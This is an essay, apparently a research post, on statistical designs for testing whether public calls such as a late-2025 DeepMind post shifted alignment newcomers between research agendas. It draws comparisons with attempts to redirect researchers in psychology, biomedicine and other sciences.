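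The tutorial's example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used 59 monthly figures for hospital admissions with acute coronary events to estimate that admissions fell by 11%. A fellowship with two cohorts a year would need almost 30 years to produce as many data points. The summer and autumn 2026 rounds at MATS provide only two points after the DeepMind post of December 2025. A line fits any two points exactly, so researchers could not tell a new trend from chance using those rounds alone.

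*The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) gives two data points on each side of the call as the bare minimum for this equation, and cites rules of thumb ranging from six to twelve. At two cohorts a year, collecting twelve on each side would take twelve years. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) found that simulated studies with ten data points in total gave unreliable estimates. With 20 data points and moderate correlation between neighbouring ones, a jump had to be about three times the random noise to have an 80% chance of detection. In a cohort of 120 with 30% in interpretability, chance alone produces noise of about four percentage points, so the jump would have to be 12 or 13 percentage points. Larger cohorts would reduce the noise but would not increase the number of data points.

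Monthly counts of forum posts would supply more data points. But posts probably cluster when fellowships end, so the analyst would have to model that seasonal pattern. The analyst should also decide before looking at the data whether to expect a jump or a gradual change, and after what delay, to avoid picking whichever version shows an effect.

The effects of several calls are also hard to separate when the calls come close together. Van Leeuwen and colleagues analysed Dutch pupils' maths scores around two pandemic lockdowns. In one group, the estimated change in the learning trend was −7.3, but it became −1.5 when they modelled the second lockdown separately and +24.8 when they instead allowed the pupils' progress to slow with age. The 80,000 Hours interview, the DeepMind post and Gao's reply all appeared between September and early December 2025, before MATS opened its general application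 for summer 2026, so no statistical model can separate their effects in that programme's data.

### Comparing forum users with outsiders

A difference-in-differences study compares a group that probably saw the call with one that probably did not, before and after. The exposed group could be first-time authors who already used LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The comparison group could be first-time authors at universities who had no contact with that community. Suppose interpretability's share falls from 40% to 32% among forum users and from 25% to 23% among the university authors. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

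(32 − 40) − (23 − 25) = −6 points

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the method requires parallel trends, meaning that both groups' shares would have changed by the same amount without the call. The groups can start at different levels. The method also requires that nobody responded to the call before its publication, which is doubtful for the people who read drafts of the DeepMind post.

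The parallel trends assumption could fail because forum users and university authors face different influences. Forum users probably heard earlier about the disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, and more of them apply to the funders and mentors who had begun to favour pragmatic work. University authors are more exposed to conference fashions. If any of these influences changed in late 2025, the estimated effect of the call would include the resulting gap.

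Analysts usually check whether the two groups moved together before the event. That helps, but it cannot show that they would have continued to do so without the event. Roth and colleagues repeat an example about boys and girls, whose average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. The divergence coincides with the usual age for bar mitzvahs, but bar mitzvahs don't cause it. The check also misses many real differences in trend. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the simulated event had no effect, but the groups were already drifting apart. Even among the simulated studies that passed the check, 25% found a "significant" effect, about five times the intended error rate.

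The groups also have to be defined by what people did before the call, because the call itself may have brought some university authors to the forum. Few people outside the forum were completely unexposed. Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* reproduces Nanda's 1 December announcement on X, which said that other interpretability researchers should follow suit. Nanda also gave a talk on the pivot the day after publishing. Suppose 60% of forum users and 20% of university authors come across a call, and it makes each of them ten percentage points less likely to choose interpretability. The shares choosing it fall by six and two points, so a study comparing the groups finds an effect of only four points instead of ten.

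Research on newspapers provides a precedent. Several British papers switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, and Ladd and Lenz compared changes in voting among their readers with changes among similar people who did not read them. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) describes that study and suggests two ways to express such results. Suppose 100 forum users read a call to leave interpretability and 66 then choose another agenda, when 60 would have done so without the call. The call moved six of the 40 people it could have moved, a "forward" persuasion rate of 15%. It accounts for six of the 66 who chose another agenda, a "backward" rate of 9%, since the other 60 would have done so anyway. If the call also drew some people *into* interpretability, as the 80,000 Hours interview may have done, these figures are lower bounds.

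Finally, treating a thousand forum users as a thousand independent tests would overstate the evidence. Roth and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty at the level at which the treatment was assigned. Here that level is the whole forum, because the DeepMind team published its post to everyone at once. Other events that winter could also have affected all the users together.

### Why shares need ratios

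Shares add up to 100%, so when one agenda's share rises, at least one other's must fall. Suppose 40 newcomers choose interpretability, 20 choose control and 40 choose other agendas. If a new grant brings 20 more people into control, interpretability's share drops from 40% to 33%, although the same 40 people still work on it. The ratio of interpretability to other agendas stays at 1, while its ratio to control falls from 2 to 1. The ratios therefore show that the change happened in control.

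The choice between shares and ratios can also decide whether a call seems to have worked. Here is an example with three agendas.

| | Interpretability | Control | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| University authors, before | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| University authors, after | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Forum users, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Forum users, after | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The estimated effect of the call can depend on whether changes in share are measured as differences or as ratios. Interpretability's share fell by 15 points among forum users and by 10 among university authors, so subtracting one change from the other suggests that the call moved five points from interpretability to control. But in both groups, interpretability went from twice as popular as control to equally popular, so the natural logarithm of that ratio (the log-ratio) fell from 0.69 to 0. The log-ratio of interpretability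 to all agendas other than control also fell by the same amount in both groups, 0.29. The two groups therefore moved in parallel on the log-ratio scale, which gives an estimated effect of zero.

*Compositional Difference-in-Differences* (Boussim, 2025) gives a simple way to calculate the counterfactual. It multiplies each agenda's original share among forum users by that agenda's growth factor among university authors (here 0.75, 1.5 and 1), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives 45%, 45% and 10%, which exactly matches the observed shares. Subtracting percentage points can even produce impossible predictions. If an agenda had 5% of forum users and fell by ten points among university authors, its predicted share would be −5%.

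Using log-ratios still requires assuming that, without the call, the *relative* appeal of any two agendas would have shifted equally in both groups. For people choosing between agendas, this seems more plausible than equal changes in percentage points, but nobody has tested it on alignment researchers. The method also fails when an agenda has no newcomers in some period, because zero has no logarithm. Boussim suggests adding a small amount to every count, and merging tiny agendas would also work.

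### A comparison built from other subfields

If no single group is a good match for interpretability, an analyst can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several groups. These could be machine learning subfields such as fairness, graph learning and federated learning. For each field, readers would sort newcomers' papers into those that solve a practical task, those that explain how something works and those that offer a new method. The analyst would then choose the weights that best reproduce interpretability's mix in the years before the DeepMind post. If interpretability later became much more practical than its synthetic control, that would be evidence that the call had an effect.

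The subfields used to build a synthetic control should not include any that the call could have affected. AI control would be a bad choice, because newcomers who left interpretability may have gone there. But the bad news about sparse autoencoders did not affect distant subfields either, so a synthetic control built from them could not remove that confounder. It would be better at accounting for causes that affected all of machine learning, such as coding agents.

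To judge whether a gap is unusual, the analyst repeats the exercise for every subfield, as if each had received the call, and ranks the gaps. With ten subfields, including interpretability, the smallest possible p-value is one in ten. Reaching the conventional 5% level requires at least 20 subfields.

The choice of scale can also change the result here. *Compositional Synthetic Controls* (Boussim, 2026) studies how New York's schools were funded after the state cut its aid. New York's change ranked seventh out of 50 (p = 0.14) when the state was matched to others on raw shares, but second (p = 0.04) when it was matched on log-ratios. The analyst should therefore choose the scale before seeing the result. Good weights are harder to find when the history before the call is short, but *Synthetic Controls with Multiple Outcomes* (Tian, Lee and Panchenko, 2023) shows that matching on several related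 outcomes can help. For interpretability, these might include papers, workshop submissions and code releases.

### How small a change could a fellowship detect?

For a simple comparison of two cohorts of equal size, the smallest change that a study would probably detect is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the original share and n is the number of people in each cohort. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. With 120 fellows per cohort and an original share of 30%, the square root is 0.059, and the smallest detectable change is about 17 points. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

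| Comparison | People per period | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 120 | 17 points |
| Applicants who reach the choice of streams | 800 | 6 points |
| All applicants | 2,200 | 4 points |
| All applicants, half of them exposed, by difference-in-differences | 1,100 in each group | 8 points |
| Fellows, if everyone in a four-person stream shares an agenda | 120, in 30 streams | 33 points |

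If half of the relevant applicants saw a call and it persuaded a quarter of those who saw it, interpretability's share would move by about four points. Counts of places could not reveal this shift, and even a count of all applicants would have only about an 80% chance of doing so. Difference-in-differences does worse than the simple comparison because it involves four smaller groups, each with its own random error, but it removes the trends that both groups share.

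The last row shows the effect of shared mentors. The basic formula treats fellows as independent, but those with the same mentor usually work on the same agenda. The correction divides the number of fellows by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of fellows in each mentor's stream and r measures how alike their agendas are, from 0 to 1. If 120 fellows work in 30 streams of four and everyone in a stream shares an agenda (r = 1), there are effectively 30 independent choices. With r = 0.5 there are 48, and the smallest detectable change is 26 points. This correction covers only random variation. If MATS deliberately picks fewer interpretability mentors, adding fellows will not remove the effect of that decision on the results.

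The applicant figures are also optimistic. MATS's general form does not ask for an agenda, so nobody could calculate the 2,200-person share today. Selection also changed during the period when an effect would have to be measured, and a larger sample would not correct for that. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, streams reviewed their own applicants until summer 2025. MATS added some central review for the next cohort and fully centralised it for summer 2026, the first general round after the DeepMind post.

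A study this weak can easily miss a real effect. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, warn against treating a non-significant result in such a study as evidence of no effect, and provide a free web tool for calculating the power of interrupted time series. Anyone planning to use fellowship data should calculate power first, because the result may show that the study is not worth doing.

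### Placebo tests and registered predictions

A placebo test repeats the study's analysis where the call could not have had an effect. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, classify such tests by whether the researcher changes the treatment, the population or the outcome.

The analyst could change the treatment by using a false publication date for the DeepMind post. If the pragmatic share of interpretability projects also seems to jump in December 2023 and December 2024, the jump in December 2025 is probably seasonal. The analyst could also change the population by using papers that the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received in August 2025 but presented after the post. A study that dates work by its presentation might credit the post with those papers, though their authors had finished them months earlier.

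It is harder to choose an outcome that the essay should not affect. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the suspected confounders must influence this outcome, but the call must not. The age of the AI models that newcomers study may meet the first condition, because new models could attract people to pragmatic work by themselves, but it fails the second, because *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends safety tasks on modern models. The share of projects that use a coding agent would be better. If it rises much faster among forum users than among outsiders, the two groups differ in how quickly they adopt new tools, which could also explain a difference in their choice of projects.

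Passing a placebo test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the estimated effect is 8 points at the real date and 4 points at a false date, each with a standard error of 3. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of about 4.2, which could easily be chance. Gelman (2018) often sees results like this mistakenly counted as a pass. *Negative controls* points out that opposing biases can also cancel out and produce a reassuring zero.

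The analyst should therefore register a prediction before seeing the data, stating the expected effect size and how close to zero a placebo result must be to pass. This is still possible for the calls made so far, even though many of the projects are finished, as long as nobody has yet sorted the projects into pragmatic and ambitious work.

### Randomising who sees the call

The cleanest design randomizes who receives the argument. A programme like MATS could invite people who register interest to join a study of how applicants choose projects. Before applications open, participants would rank the agendas. A random half would then receive an essay urging them to consider neglected work, and the other half a guide of equal length on writing a good application. The main outcome would be the agenda each person later puts first on the real application form. The analysis would keep everyone sent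 the essay in the essay group, including people who never opened it, because those who open it may already be thinking of leaving a crowded agenda.

The DeepMind post has circulated for a year, so the trial would need a new essay. The programme could instead send figures on crowding, such as last year's number of applicants per place in each agenda. These would test a different mechanism, because an applicant might choose control for the better odds of admission without believing that the field needs more control researchers. Sending the figures to a third group would let the study compare their effect with the essay's.

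With 2,200 participants in two equal groups, the trial could detect an effect of 5 or 6 points. If only half of the recipients opened the essay, the effect on those readers would have to be about 11 points for the trial to detect it, which is large for one email.

The main ethical difficulty is withholding useful information from people making a career decision, especially if the programme knows that some streams are much more crowded. One solution is to record everyone's choices a week before the deadline, then send all the material to everyone and let them change their applications. The essay could also harm a newcomer who gives up an agenda that suited them and then fails to get a place in another. Participants should therefore know that they may receive one-sided arguments, and should get the best reply to the essay with the rest of the material at the end. The people who select fellows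 should not know who received what.

Applicants also talk to each other. If 30% of the comparison group hears the argument from friends and responds to it as strongly as the people who were sent it, the measured effect shrinks by 30%. Randomising whole university clubs would reduce this spread, but members of a club tend to make similar choices. With clubs of 20 and a modest similarity (r = 0.05), the smallest detectable effect would rise to nearly 8 points. The outcome should be applications rather than places, because when people in the essay group leave an interpretability stream, someone in the comparison group may get the vacant place.

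Even a perfect trial would measure only how a private message affects applicants. A public call can also change what mentors offer, what funders support and what beginners think their peers admire.

### A protocol for the December 2025 call

Nobody randomised exposure to the DeepMind post, so difference-in-differences is probably the best available design. Because the post was a call to rework interpretability, the outcome to measure is the share of newcomers' interpretability projects that are pragmatic.

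| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Newcomers | People leading their first alignment project, if it is on interpretability |
| Outcome | Odds that the project is pragmatic rather than ambitious |
| Exposed group | People who had posted or commented on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum at least a year before starting the project |
| Comparison group | University authors with no forum activity, alignment fellowship or co-author from the community |
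| Before | Projects begun from April to August 2025 |
| After | Projects begun from December 2025 to April 2026 and public by January 2027 |
| Placebo dates | The same pairs of months one and two years earlier |

Two readers who do not know a project's date or its author's group would classify it as pragmatic if it uses an objective task connected to a safety goal. Subject matter is not a reliable guide to whether a project is pragmatic, because even a test of understanding can have a right answer to check against. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* approves of one such test, in which researchers hid a goal in a model and others tried to find it. Method is not a reliable guide either, because a newcomer can train a probe without any safety task in mind, even though *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* associates pragmatic work with lightweight tools such as probes.

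The window's two five-month periods avoid several confounders. The first begins after the main disappointing results on sparse autoencoders and ends before the 80,000 Hours interview. The second ends before Anthropic released its natural language autoencoders in May 2026. The comparison group should account for ordinary seasonal differences, and the placebo dates would show whether it does. The later part of the 2024–25 placebo includes the sparse autoencoder results, so a jump there would suggest how strongly forum users react to bad news about a method.

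Mentors are harder to account for because many forum users are also fellows. The main analysis should exclude anyone supervised by an author of the post, since those newcomers may simply have done the projects they were offered. It should report other fellows separately. A project's start date can come from the first entry in its public code or, if that isn't available, from its authors.

The study could register the prediction that the pragmatic share will rise by at least 15 percentage points more among forum users than among outsiders. That is a large effect, but a smaller one would be hard to detect. If the original pragmatic share is 30% and each group has 250 newcomers in each period, which may be optimistic, the study could detect an effect of about 16 percentage points or more.

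An estimate of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 13, would count against the prediction, because the interval excludes 15. An estimate of 8 points, with an interval from −3 to 19, would be inconclusive, because the interval includes both 0 and 15. A rise of 20 points would still count against an effect of the call if rises of about the same size appeared at the placebo dates, or if the pragmatic share among forum users had already been rising that fast during the summer of 2025.

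## What happened after similar calls in other sciences

Researchers in other sciences have also urged their colleagues to change what they study, and some counted years later how many had done so. Funders have tried to bring about similar changes with money. These efforts give a rough idea of how much change to expect from an essay alone.

### Psychologists and the WEIRD paper

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan complained that psychologists drew conclusions about all humans from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Like the DeepMind post, their paper was a call to rework, because psychologists could keep their topics as long as they studied more varied people. The paper received over 3,000 citations in about six years.

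*The Persistent Sampling Bias in Developmental Psychology* (Nielsen, Haun and colleagues, 2017) compared every paper that three leading journals of child development published in 2008, before the call, with every paper they published in 2015. Papers with participants from the United States, other English-speaking countries or the rest of Europe made up 91.67% of 361 papers in 2008 and 92.37% of 383 papers in 2015. With so few papers, chance could move the difference by about four percentage points either way, so there could have been a small improvement but not a large one. There was plenty of room for improvement. Of 1,582 papers from 2006 to 2010, ten had participants from Africa and 23 had non-human primates.

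Norenzayan and Henrich, who co-wrote the original call, reached the same conclusion ten years later. *Beyond WEIRD* (Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich, 2020) reviewed other researchers' audits under the heading "The needle hasn't moved". In one, Rad and colleagues found that roughly 95% of participants in the journal *Psychological Science* were from WEIRD populations in both 2014 and 2017. Jeffrey Arnett had found 96% in six other leading journals for 2003 to 2007.

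Arnett's study also supplied a baseline for American samples, and Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, later repeated it.

| Audit | What it measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | Papers with Western participants, three developmental journals | 91.7% (2008) | 92.4% (2015) |
| Rad and colleagues | WEIRD participants, *Psychological Science* | about 95% (2014) | about 95% (2017) |
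| Arnett, then Thalmayer and colleagues | American samples, leading psychology journals | 68% (2003–07) | a little over 60% (reported in 2021) |

The last row is the only one with a noticeable change, and most of it came from more samples in other English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Samples from the rest of the world, where most people live, were still only 4–5% of the total. Another team looked at more journals over a longer period and found a slightly faster move away from American samples. Thalmayer and colleagues objected that this team had sorted samples only into American and non-American. Someone who recorded only whether newcomers had left interpretability could make the same mistake, because those newcomers might have gone to another crowded agenda.

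Even if the 2010 paper caused the whole fall in American samples, its effect was about eight points over roughly a decade. A comparison of two fellowship cohorts could reliably detect only a change at least about twice that size.

None of these audits had a comparison group, so they might have missed an effect of the paper. For example, if cheap online surveys of Americans would otherwise have raised the WEIRD share, a flat share would be a modest success. Later figures don't help much. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, 2026) examined 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that 8.7% came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because the grouping includes Eastern Europe and leaves out most of Asia.

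The call may also have made the data worse. In *Psychological Science*, the share of studies that gave no information about where their participants came from rose from 11% in 2014 to about a quarter in 2017. Apicella and colleagues worried that researchers were leaving this out to avoid criticism for narrow sampling. Alignment researchers would distort a count of agendas in much the same way if they relabelled their interpretability projects as other work.

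### Why agreement did not change the samples

Psychologists don't seem to have rejected the argument. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023) wrote in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* that the field had come to acknowledge the problem widely but had still made little progress. Psychologists were able to change other habits: *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice* audited 728 empirical articles published in *Psychological Science* between 2019 and 2024 and found that research practices improved markedly over those six years.

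The money and time needed to heed each call probably explain much of the difference. According to Nielsen and colleagues, research with varied populations takes extra money and sometimes years of building trust, with little immediate return. A psychologist who agreed with the 2010 paper still had deadlines to meet and could easily recruit undergraduates. Heeding the DeepMind post is much easier, since trying a simple method first can even save time. But a newcomer who heeds Wentworth's call may spend years on hard problems with nothing to publish.

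Apicella and colleagues thought that economics had done better. They had no systematic count, but their impression was that economists using psychological measures had steadily diversified their samples. They gave more of the credit to people who had come from economic history and development economics than to the behavioural economists already there. If they are right, recruiting people with different training, as Wentworth hoped to do with physicists, can change a field faster than persuading the people already in it.

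### The price of a change of topic

Biomedical researchers choose most of their own topics, but the US National Institutes of Health also sets money aside for grant competitions on topics it wants studied. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, and concluded that even a small change requires a substantial amount.

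For each competition, Myers combined data on the money on offer (usually $2–3 million), how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the competition's aims, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists pass up a large sum for an unfamiliar topic but apply for a smaller one close to their existing work, we can infer how much they dislike changing topics. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), he estimated the cost of a 30% change in a scientist's work at roughly $4 million in expected funding. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $2 million grant with a one-in-five chance counts as $400,000.

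An earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), stated the result differently: changing direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a modest change, which Myers illustrated in an appendix. For a virologist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is about the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

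Money affected whether researchers applied much less than their familiarity with the topic did. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being in the top percentile for similarity to a competition's topic raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

Part of the price of switching may reflect the topics themselves. NIH staff told Myers that they used these competitions to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and scientists may have neglected those topics because they found them unattractive. Congress also influences the choice of topics, and may have the opposite effect by favouring promising ones. The same problem would affect any attempt to put a price on moving from interpretability to agent foundations, because some newcomers would object to working on agent foundations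 rather than to switching.

To check whether the winners' work changed, Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but according to Myers, both effects faded after four to five years. Segerie's essay is less than three and a half years old, so even the earliest alignment data can't yet show whether newcomers who changed agenda will stay with the new one.

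### Losing applicants and unchanged papers

A Swedish study offers more encouraging evidence that calls can change what scientists work on. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) used difference-in-differences to compare applicants to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with similar scientists who didn't apply. Applicants' research moved closer to the topic of the call than non-applicants' did, and rejected applicants moved about as far as funded ones.

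Perhaps writing a proposal drew people into the subject, and they carried on without the grant. They may equally have applied because they were already moving into it. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have distinguished between these explanations. If the first is right, a funder can change what people work on without paying most of them, and Open Philanthropy's request for proposals may have influenced many newcomers who received no grant. If the second is right, the call mainly revealed a shift already under way.

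The Swedish result is hard to reconcile with Myers's finding that winners moved more than losers. The studies differ in country, field and method, and the rejected Swedish applicants may have found money for the same topic elsewhere.

Funders can change what they fund more reliably than what scientists eventually publish. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues compared health programmes at the European Union and the NIH in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023). They trained a text classifier on examples experts had sorted into five kinds of research, from basic biology to health policy, then applied it to descriptions of more than 26,000 projects. From 2008–14 to 2015–21, the EU's collaborative health projects shifted markedly towards research on diagnosis, whole populations and health systems. The EU bases its calls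 for these projects on its own strategy.

The European Research Council (ERC) is also EU-funded but lets scientists propose any topic. Its life science projects stayed much more stable, as did those in two NIH programmes that mostly leave the choice of topic to researchers. The EU therefore probably asked for something other than basic biology and chose the proposals that offered it, since European scientists had not all lost interest in the subject at the same time.

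Yet the papers from the EU's collaborative projects changed only moderately, and basic biology remained central to them. Delay may explain some of the gap, since papers can appear years after a grant begins. Applicants also have an incentive to describe their plans in the funder's terms, whereas in papers they report what they did. For alignment, this is a reason to trust a fellow's finished work more than the project description that won them the place.

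### What researchers lose by moving

Scientists have good reasons to stay in their field, because moving can damage a career. Ryan Hill and colleagues measured this "pivot penalty" in a 2025 study. They compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited before, so a heart specialist who suddenly cites mostly computing journals has made a large pivot. Papers further from their authors' earlier work had less impact. An evaluator for The Unjournal praised the data but thought that Hill and colleagues had given too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and to other explanations, such as rewards that arrive later (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025).

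Physicists seem to show the opposite pattern. *Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) compared the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists. Those whose topics had changed most were more likely to have gained citations, and moving to a fashionable field didn't explain the gain. But the study included only physicists with at least 16 papers. If 100 people change topic, 40 flourish and 60 give up, a study like this may include only the 40, as Yu and colleagues warn.

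The two findings can both be true, because a scientist's first paper in a new area may do badly while those who settle there may eventually do well. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, reviewed other studies that fit this explanation. In those studies, successful researchers concentrated on one or two topics at a time but changed topics over their careers.

Alnor's results suggest that a good mentor could reduce the penalty. In nearly a million biomedical papers, a team's experience with a topic predicted citations much better than how narrowly the team specialised in it. Alnor measured experience by adding up all the members' earlier work, so a beginner who writes a paper with a veteran of AI control would count as part of an experienced team. These are correlations, and good teams may attract good people. Still, a call for newcomers to join a neglected agenda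 may send them where experienced mentors are hardest to find.

### Moves under pressure

Large numbers of scientists do change topic when the pressure is great enough. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?*, 67% of the scientists who wrote the 89,000 COVID-19 papers of 2020 had no relevant earlier research. That figure covers only people who wrote about COVID-19, so it doesn't measure what fraction of all scientists changed topic. The pandemic also gave them a much stronger reason to change than an essay would.

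Tension between the United States and China put a different sort of pressure on scientists, as the US Department of Justice's "China Initiative", a campaign against economic espionage, made some collaborations and subjects risky. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written several papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. From 2019, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. They also changed topics more, even in papers they published before winning any new grant, so new funding can't fully explain the change.

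Scientists who changed topics lost less funding, but switching seemed to protect only the senior ones. Junior scientists showed some signs of switching more and got no measurable protection from it. Scientists chose whether to switch, so those who did may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern holds in alignment, people who call for a change of direction can make one more safely than the people they advise. Nanda moved with a team, a salary and a reputation, whereas a newcomer who leaves interpretability after one project may have only that project to show the next mentor.

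Li and colleagues also found that scientists with Chinese collaborators were more likely to stop publishing altogether. By the end of 2021, 92% were still active, compared with 95% of the comparison group. An analyst who looked only at the topics of those still publishing would have missed part of the response.

### Why alignment newcomers may respond differently

Newcomers to alignment should be much easier to move than the scientists in these studies. Myers attributes the cost of changing direction partly to specialised knowledge and partly to equipment, and a single item of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000. Someone who has spent three months on interpretability has little of either to lose. Hill's measure can't count a person's first paper as a pivot, because there is no earlier work to compare it with. Myers's $4 million and the flat line in developmental psychology are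 therefore poor forecasts for fellowship applicants.

However, other causes, such as new courses and free tools, can also move newcomers more easily than professors. So a large shift among newcomers is less surprising than the same shift among professors, but it isn't better evidence that the essay caused it.

Alignment is also a small community whose members read the same forums, so a call can reach much of its audience within days. That reach may not change much, since in psychology a famous paper and wide agreement did little to change who took part in experiments. A small community may influence newcomers more in other ways, because they know which projects their peers admire and may meet or work near someone who has made such a call.

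The largest difference is that people who issue calls in alignment often also select fellows. Henrich and his co-authors could choose their own students but had little control over who else entered psychology, a vast field. Nanda's applicants have reason to propose pragmatic projects whether or not they agree with him. For them, the DeepMind post is more like an NIH competition than the 2010 paper, because they can win a place and lose almost nothing by switching agendas.

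The Swedish study suggests a way to test whether the argument convinced applicants, by looking at what those Nanda turned down do next. Those who do pragmatic projects for mentors who would have accepted either kind probably believe in the approach, while those who go back to reverse-engineering circuits probably wrote their applications to suit Nanda.
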